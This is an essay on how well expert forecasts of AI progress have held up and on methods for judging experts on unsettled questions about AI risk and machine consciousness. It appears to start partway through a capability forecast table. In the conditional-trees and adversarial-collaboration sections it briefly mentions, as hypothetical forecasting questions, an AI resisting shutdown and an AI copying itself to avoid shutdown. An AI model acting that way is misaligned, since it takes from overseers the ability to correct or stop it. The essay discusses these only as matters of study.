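| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | By 2033 | Missed the 2016 date: robots were still far too slow in 2022 |
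| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | By 2033 | Early: reached by about 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | By 2033 | Early: reached by about 2023 |
| Fine-tune a language model from a one-sentence instruction | Not asked | By 2028 | Early: reached by about 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By 2033 | Early: reached by 2025 |
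| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and think of them too | 2059 | Between 2033 and 2047 | Partly reached |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | After 2047 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

The largest errors are in mathematics. In 2016, researchers thought AI would need until the middle of the century to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. The 2023 respondents were much closer, but they still thought it could take up to ten years, and it took two.

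The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. ESPAI's wording requires AI to solve such a problem "without more input from humans", so whether the 2026 proof counts depends on how much the mathematicians contributed. The task as worded remains undone if they supplied important ideas, but if they did little more than pose the problem, AI completed it more than 20 years before the forecast date. One early success doesn't refute the forecast, which gave a 50% chance of success by that date, but the Putnam result makes it harder to attribute the error to bad luck.

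Researchers were sometimes too optimistic, as they were about laundry. Respondents in the 2022 and 2023 rounds gave later dates than those in the 2016 round for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, not long before AI began to do tasks earlier than predicted.

These questions are harder to settle than the table suggests. ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and there is no official judge. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human players at the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, three years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey, but the milestone required beating the best players at least half the time. DeepMind moved on to other projects, and nobody knows whether another year's work would have been enough.

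To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits curves that start at zero on the day of the survey, so the 50% date is always in the future, even for a task that AI can already do. The 2023 dates for Python and school essays are therefore not evidence that researchers had failed to notice ChatGPT. The 2016 dates are imprecise because as few as 24 people answered about a task, compared with about 250 per task in 2023.

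### LEAP's forecasts for coding and longer tasks

Some of the LEAP panellists' much more recent forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025, they predicted the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

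This was a smaller jump than it sounds. A reader pointed out in the comments on the article that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, the standard error of a score of 33% is about 12 percentage points. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, because they were forecasting the best score, not underlying ability. The superforecasters also disagreed a lot, which their median doesn't show. A quarter of them had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

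Another of LEAP's questions used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed a given share of the time. A model's 50% horizon is much longer than its 80% horizon. GPT-5's are 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes respectively, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025).

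| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters), April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes, 8 May 2026 |
| 50% horizon | 24 hours (Ajeya Cotra), January 2026 | Up to 27 hours, November 2026 |

LEAP's forecast was for the 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised it most of the way to the level forecast for the end of the year. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. In the XPT, the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but in LEAP they expected faster progress.

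The 27-hour figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It is a 50% horizon, so we can't compare it directly with LEAP's forecast. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held, 27 hours at 50% would correspond to about five hours at 80%, and LEAP's forecast would already be too low. METR also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an 80% horizon would grow from three hours to eight in about five months.

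In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts were "much too conservative". By November, the figure was 27 hours, close to her January median.

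METR had switched to a new set of harder tasks by then, and results from the two sets may not be fully comparable. The old set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) estimated that this often made results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour result was 5.3 to 66 hours.

The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis predicted benchmark scores more accurately than LEAP's experts did. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on one set of software problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were much further off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the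 end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Does faster progress mean more danger?

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI's progress must also have underestimated its dangers. Whether they did depends on how speed enters their estimate. For a disaster by 2100, we can write:

P(disaster) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(disaster, if so)

Faster progress raises the first factor, but many experts already put it high. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Raising that to 100% would increase the risk by only a quarter, for example from 4% to 5%.

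The effect is larger if rapid progress makes AI more dangerous when it arrives. LEAP's experts seem to think it does, since their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Evidence of rapid progress should therefore make them more worried. But a higher benchmark score is only weak evidence that AI will do everything the rapid scenario requires by 2030.

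Most of the forecasts that turned out too low were about tasks with answers that a computer can check, while a forecast of catastrophe also depends on how people respond and on AI's judgment. METR's latest tests show weaknesses in that judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

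Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the date researchers gave for HLMI moved much closer, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. The XPT's superforecasters mostly doubted that AI could or would kill everyone, however soon it arrived, and an AI winning an Olympiad medal doesn't settle whether they were right.

One settled question concerned danger more directly. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone cause harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many of them had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without specialist training. They underestimated a dangerous capability, but the rating doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

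### No answers yet about consciousness

No question about machine consciousness has been settled, so the answers can't be scored yet, even where the date in the question has passed. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system with subjective experience already existed in 2024, and Caviola and Saad asked whether a digital mind would exist by 2025.

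## Can experts be tested on questions that may never be settled?

Researchers have devised several ways to test experts on questions whose answers aren't known. They can score experts on related questions that can be settled, reward them for predicting one another's judgments, or look for nearer-term events that should change a long-range estimate. Each method assumes that what it measures is a good guide to the accuracy of answers that can't be checked.

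### Weighting experts by their scores on other questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it to judge volcanic hazards on Montserrat, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain the procedure in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. The organisers write the questions they care about, along with calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the organisers do or soon will. For every question, each expert gives three figures that they judge the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

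The organisers then give each expert two scores on the calibration questions. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. The true value should fall outside the range from the low to the high figure about one time in ten. This table shows how quickly extra misses become implausible:

| Misses in ten questions | Chance of at least that many, if the ranges are sound |
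|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.16% |
| 7 | About 1 in 110,000 |

(The full score also checks how often the truth falls on each side of the middle figure.) The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can do well by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness

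Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions they care about.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts scored so low on statistical accuracy that a well-calibrated person would do that badly less than one time in twenty. The researchers weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of each study's calibration questions, then scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts did better because they gave narrower ranges, although their statistical accuracy was slightly lower.

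Much of the improvement in single-figure predictions didn't require weighting experts by performance. A simple average of the experts' middle figures had errors about 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecasts. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights removed most of that difference. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle figures was 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true number, 200.

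Earlier tests of the weights had mixed results. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested them on questions that had not been used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that he found them ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Colson and Cooke consider his test biased against the weights. They also acknowledge that almost all the evidence comes from calibration questions, because the questions that prompt a study rarely get answers.

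The method therefore assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the others. Hanea and Nane recommend using calibration questions from the same field and in the same format, and warn that skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Such questions are easy to find for salmonella. For human extinction, the closest match would be yes-or-no questions about very unlikely events. It takes roughly a hundred of those to distinguish a forecaster who says 5% from one who correctly says 1%. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined used between 7 and 17 calibration questions each.

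Organisers could use questions about AI benchmarks or revenue instead, but skill at forecasting those may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would give little support to either side. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, adds that few people have expertise in both AI development and the areas where AI might do harm.

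### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT organisers used for their longest-range questions, doesn't require known answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully should therefore forecast what they think careful research would show, which is also their best estimate of the truth.

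People can also match one another without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The three would win the prize for matching whether they all said zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one person always does the work and that the others know this. They also assume that people who do the work expect others who do it to reach the same answer. This second assumption is doubtful for AI risk, since well-informed people in the XPT still disagreed widely after months of discussion.

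Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, one for prizes for predicting a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a prize draw that had nothing to do with accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters also answered. Lower scores are better:

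| Group | Median error score |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 |
| Rewarded for predicting superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used people's full range of estimates. But the questions were less than four weeks from being settled, and superforecasters are good at questions like that, so predicting the superforecasters' answers was nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works when panelists have no proven skill at the question.

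A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but their forecasts of the number of deaths were far too low. Their combined median for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who expected the true figure would have lost money by reporting it, unless the other team expected it too.

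The same incentive discourages people from using evidence that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that in a team of 50, where each member has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that everyone misses it is only 0.5%. This answers the concern about an obscure article, but not about an argument that most people would read and reject. After the second study, 7 of the 19 participants who completed a questionnaire said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though the difference between the two was small on average.

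### When an answer is more popular than people expect

A method from the economist Dražen Prelec avoids rewarding people for joining the majority. Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and also asks respondents to predict how others will answer. Here are some invented results:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 60% | 40% |
| Average predicted share | 80% | 20% |
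| Log of actual share ÷ predicted share | −0.29 | 0.69 |

"Yes" wins the vote, but "no" is twice as popular as people predicted, so "no" is the "surprisingly popular" answer. It is also correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this realise that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority, while people who don't know it expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) explain the logic with two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Respondents know these percentages but aren't sure which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, lower than predicted, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital.

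Across 490 questions on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21% fewer errors than choosing the majority answer. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge.

Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had already used the same comparison to reward honesty. Its scoring system gives each answer the logarithm in the table's last row, and respondents also earn points for predicting other people's answers accurately. Under the system's assumptions, respondents get the best expected score by telling the truth, even if they think few others share their view, although their honest answers can still be wrong.

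The surprisingly popular answer is informative only if the truth affects how people vote. In the example, the share who say yes depends on whether Philadelphia is the capital, because some people know the capital. Suppose a survey asks whether any existing machine is conscious, and 30% of experts would say yes whether or not one is. The vote contains no information about whether any machine is conscious. If the experts had predicted 15%, "yes" would be surprisingly popular, but only because they had misjudged their colleagues. Prelec and colleagues accept that the method can't do better than the evidence respondents have.

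The survey by Caviola and Saad shows how this could mislead people. They asked participants to predict their own expert group's median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040. AI specialists predicted 32% on average, but their group's median was 50%. Professional forecasters predicted about 30%, but their group's median was 15%. Prelec's method doesn't apply directly because participants gave probabilities rather than votes. Still, high estimates were more popular than predicted among AI specialists, and low estimates were more popular than predicted among forecasters. At most one of these differences can indicate the right answer.

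### Do people who predict opinion well judge risk better?

Intersubjective accuracy measures how well a person predicts other respondents' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such measures alongside ordinary accuracy scores where objective scoring is impossible. If good judgment helps people both to understand others and to assess danger, the XPT result is a reason to favour the lower estimates.

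But the same result could appear without any difference in judgment. Suppose 80 members of a panel put a risk at 1% and 20 put it at 10%, and everyone assumes that others think as they do. The panel's median is 1%, so the 80 predict it perfectly and the 20 don't. High intersubjective accuracy then goes with low estimates, whatever the true risk. If the organisers had recruited 80 people who put the risk at 10% and 20 who put it at 1%, high accuracy would go with high estimates. The XPT had far more superforecasters than AI experts, so the make-up of the panel may explain part of the result.

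Caviola and Saad found no reliable link between intersubjective accuracy and beliefs about digital minds. They tested about 50 correlations and found four that were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the clearest pattern, participants who better predicted their peers' answers expected digital minds to multiply faster once the first one existed. Caviola and Saad warn that these participants may simply have been better at guessing who else was taking the survey.

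Forecasts that have since been settled show how far expert opinion can be from the truth. Someone who exactly predicted AI researchers' 2016 forecast for the Putnam competition would have had perfect intersubjective accuracy, but the date the researchers gave was about 25 years too late. Knowing what experts think helps predict what they will advise or how they will vote, but it helps predict the outcomes they forecast only to the extent that they are right.

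### Would nearer events change people's minds?

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that should change an estimate for 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that would significantly change that estimate. Each event could branch into further questions. The team used the interviews to write 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answers.

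The value of a question depends on how much the answer would change someone's estimate and on how likely each answer is. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%. They think there is a 10% chance that an AI will seriously resist shutdown by 2030. If it does, they will raise their estimate to 11%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 1%. These numbers are coherent, because the two possible estimates average out to the present one:

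0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

On average, the answer will change the estimate by 1.8 percentage points (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1). Asking about an event that would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening is much less useful, because the answer will change the estimate by an average of about 0.1 points.

Eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were. In this table, 100% would be the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction by 2100:

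| Question | Average value |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes, movement or similar freedoms by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Most informative of ten popular questions from forecasting sites | 0.28% |

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Even the best questions provided only a small fraction of the information that the answer itself would. The figures depend on eight people's predictions of how they would react to events, and people may change their minds less than they expect. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

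In the follow-up to the XPT that Karger described, the Forecasting Research Institute also looked for informative questions, hoping to bring two opposing groups closer together. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to test their views. The institute recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

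The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their estimates changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities in AI by 2030, such as the ability to copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close the gap by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair, or roughly 5%. This is an average over the possible answers, so a particular answer could move people further.

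Probability theory helps explain why the answer to a question may close so little of the gap between the two sides. Anyone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now. So if both sides give an event the same probability, they can't expect learning whether it happens to bring them closer on average, however important the event is. A question is most useful when the sides expect different answers and would change their minds based on the result, and the groups found few such questions that would be settled before 2030.

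The two groups disagreed most about later events. Both thought AI would surpass people at most economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and we can't directly settle who is right about later centuries by checking forecasts for 2030.

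### Testing rival theories of consciousness

Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, but they can test their theories on people, who can report what they see. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of global workspace theory, including Stanislas Dehaene, and of integrated information theory, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch. The two sides agreed in advance on the experiments and each theory's predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the tests.

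The consortium published its main results in *Nature* in 2025. It had recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time. Some had scans, while others already had electrodes in their brains as part of treatment for epilepsy. These were some of the main predictions:

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image does | Found in some areas |
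| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised with one another | Not found |
| Global workspace | The front of the brain represents what the person sees | Found for only some features |
| Global workspace | A burst of activity spreads when the image disappears | Mostly not found |

Each theory had some success but also failed on predictions its own supporters had accepted. Neither side gave up its theory. A supporter can always blame a failed prediction on the measurements, or on an extra assumption that linked the theory to the experiment. The early results in 2023 didn't calm the dispute, and a few months later more than a hundred researchers signed the open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

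The experiments still showed both camps where their theories had trouble with the evidence, which an opinion survey can't do. A clear win for one side could also have changed estimates of whether machines can be conscious, since the two theories disagree about whether the right software is enough for consciousness. But the evidence would have been about human brains, so someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue could accept that a global workspace produces experience in people and still deny that a computer with the same organisation would have any.

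## What does agreement among untested experts prove?

When experiments don't change either side's mind, as the Cogitate tests didn't, people often count how many experts hold each view. Agreement is useful evidence when many knowledgeable people reach the same answer separately, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. But this assumes that they are good at answering the question and that their errors are unrelated, and an opinion survey doesn't establish either.

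### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet made the argument precise in 1785. His theorem is about a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two conditions. Every voter must have the same chance *p* of being right, and it must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that one person's being right or wrong tells us nothing about whether the next person is. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is:

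P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

| Voters | Majority right if *p* is 60% | Majority right if *p* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A larger group is more likely to reach the right answer if its members do better than chance, and less likely if they do worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who is right about most things can still be usually wrong about a particular kind of case, such as trials in which lying witnesses seem honest. A track record would show whether a group of experts does better or worse than chance. Without one, we have to assume that they do better.

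Independence is also hard to achieve. Voters who never speak to one another can make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. ESPAI's respondents answered alone, but they had read many of the same papers.

Suppose the evidence is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% when it is misleading, or 62% overall. The majority of a huge group will almost always be right when the evidence is sound and wrong when it is misleading. It will be right about 80% of the time, and extra voters can't improve on that. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence condition as "notoriously violated" and prove a similar result, that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

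### When 2,778 people count as five

Shared error limits averages of probabilities in the same way. Let *v* be the variance of each person's error, a measure of its typical size, and suppose that a share *r* of it is common to everyone. The correlation between any two people's errors is then *r*. As with the XPT's forecasts, averaging *n* answers shrinks only the part that is not shared:

variance of the average = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

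For *m* people with completely independent errors, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of respondents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this loss of information in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The table applies the formula to a small group, the size of the XPT's AI expert group, and a large one, the size of the 2023 ESPAI sample.

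| Correlation between errors | 30 people count as | 2,778 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, surveying the larger group gives hardly more evidence about the truth than surveying the smaller one, although it measures researchers' opinions far more precisely. Surveying another 2,778 AI researchers would barely raise the effective number of independent opinions above five, while surveying 2,778 equally competent people whose errors were unrelated to the first group's would double it to ten.

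Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in estimates of extinction risk. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations from other fields. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. We can't put these numbers directly into the formula, because they describe experts' judgments rather than their errors, and good judges agree partly because they respond to the same facts. Still, they suggest 0.2 is not an especially pessimistic guess.

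### When does a consensus reflect knowledge?

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, proposes asking what best explains an agreement. Experts may agree because they know the answer, but they may also have been lucky, shared a bias, or hidden their differences for the good of the group. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists drafted a US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

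Experts can also be wrong together without sharing the same bias. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. An influential paper seemed to have disproved the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology implied that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from continuous treatment than from a single course of antibiotics. These separate influences all favoured the same wrong answer. In 1984, Barry Marshall argued for the bacterial theory by infecting himself with the bacteria, then curing himself with antibiotics.

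Miller thinks knowledge is likely to be the best explanation of a consensus that meets three conditions, each a matter of degree. First, the experts must share standards, so that they mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. Second, several different lines of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. Third, the experts must be socially diverse, with different backgrounds and interests. To show why diversity matters as well as evidence, Miller imagines that many kinds of studies all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies funded them all.

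It is especially hard for a survey to establish that respondents share standards. Miller discusses the philosopher Steve Fuller, whose typical example of an "accidental" consensus is agreement among people answering a poll. Each respondent has their own reasons, and the pollster doesn't check that they all understood the question the same way. Miller agrees that an accidental consensus can't be based on knowledge, but he requires less than Fuller does for a consensus to count as non-accidental.

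### Is it like the consensus on climate change?

The historian Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that were sceptical. Miller explains in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that she based her case on the evidence for human-caused warming rather than on that count. She argued that the theory had support from observations, made successful predictions, survived attempts to refute it, drew on several kinds of evidence and explained what scientists saw. Anyone who distrusts the count can examine the temperature records and the models instead.

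Miller objects that, by Oreskes' criteria, the theory would deserve belief even if most scientists rejected it, so the consensus itself adds no reason to believe it. That seems right for someone who can assess the evidence. For everyone else, the consensus is a useful sign that the evidence exists, provided there is some way to check that it does.

Surveys about AI risk have much less to support them. Researchers can measure what AI systems do now and how quickly they are improving. But forecasting human extinction from those measurements takes a chain of arguments about what goals future systems will have and how people will respond, and there is no series of similar events on which to test a model. The experts also lack shared standards, which is partly why the two sides in the adversarial collaboration struggled to find evidence that would bring their views closer. They are not very diverse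 either, since ESPAI's respondents had all published at the same few venues and were mostly men.

Experts on machine consciousness are more diverse, at least in their disciplines. About half of the consciousness researchers surveyed by Francken and colleagues named more than one field of expertise. But the respondents did not agree on what they were studying. About 61% thought people have experiences beyond what they can access in thought, and 35% thought consciousness requires higher-order states, meaning mental states about other mental states. Their evidence also comes mostly from humans and other animals, so even varied evidence can't settle the question for machines.

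### Three things people call a consensus

Suppose 100 experts all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. If researchers ask them whether a catastrophe is likely, all 100 will say no. If researchers ask for a probability, all 100 will say 5%. If someone circulates a statement that preventing a catastrophe should be a global priority, all 100 might sign it. One newspaper could report that experts agree a catastrophe is unlikely, another that they see a 1 in 20 chance of one, and a third that 100 experts have issued a warning. All three reports would accurately describe the same opinions.

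A majority answer, a median probability and a signed statement can each hide disagreement too. Although 67% of the consciousness researchers surveyed said machines could be conscious, a third did not. A median of 5% could come from 49 people who answer 0%, two who answer 5% and 49 who answer 50%. In May 2023, hundreds of people, including more than 100 AI professors, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who put that risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have signed it.

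Signing a statement is also a public act. Miller follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert in treating a consensus as a joint commitment to let a claim stand as the group's position, even if not all members privately believe it. A signed statement is closer to such a commitment than a survey is, but an anonymous survey is better for finding out what people privately think.

### The letter about integrated information theory

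The dispute over integrated information theory shows how a signed letter and a survey can give different pictures of a field. On 15 September 2023, 124 scholars posted a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, they thought the theory received more attention than its evidence deserved. They also worried about what would happen if the public came to see it as proven. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* quotes their concern that this would affect the treatment of coma patients and debates about abortion and AI sentience.

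Some of the theory's own critics objected to the letter. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes descriptions of the letter as "so bad" and "unsupported by good reasoning". The Conversation's writer, who had also criticised the theory, pointed out that almost half of the respondents to Francken and colleagues' survey had found the theory promising.

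Both sides restated their cases in March 2025. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) expanded the criticism. Its list of names includes the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, so it is not a sample of people who run experiments on consciousness. Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and his colleagues replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025). *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) defended the theory as legitimate science, despite the present limits of its evidence.

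In a later online poll of 60 people who had published on theories of consciousness between 2013 and 2023, only 8% (about five people) fully agreed with the letter, 20% did not agree at all, and the rest were somewhere in between. The sample was small, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

These results are compatible. If the field had 1,550 members, 124 signatories would be 8% of it. The letter also combined several claims, and a researcher who thought the theory overrated but not pseudoscientific could only sign all of it or none. Poll respondents could agree partially, and most did. Respondents to the earlier survey judged whether the theory was promising, and someone can think a theory unpromising without calling it pseudoscience.

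### Do experts agree that current AI is not conscious?

Experts disagree more about whether conscious AI already exists than the surveys first suggest. Most philosophers polled in 2020 rejected consciousness in the AI systems of the time, and the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues in May 2024 gave a median probability of 1% that a conscious AI already existed. But those researchers' mean was 12.5%. Since half the answers were 1% or lower, the other half must have averaged about 24%. People who see a one in four chance that a conscious AI already exists may think it unlikely, but they don't agree that there isn't one.

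Neither group consisted mainly of consciousness specialists, and the survey of specialists didn't ask about existing machines. Dreksler and colleagues also note that experts disagree about how to define and detect subjective experience.

People who think current AI is not conscious also have different reasons. Depending on their theory, they may think that conventional computer chips can't produce consciousness, that today's models have the wrong design for it, or that a machine would have to be alive to be conscious.

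In one way, this variety makes the answer more secure. If the probability of consciousness is low under every serious theory, it is low overall, and we don't need to know which theory is right. But the theories don't all give low probabilities, as the model built by Chandaria and colleagues showed. The agreement could also end quickly. If a company built a system with a proper global workspace, some experts would have to change their answer to yes, but others wouldn't.

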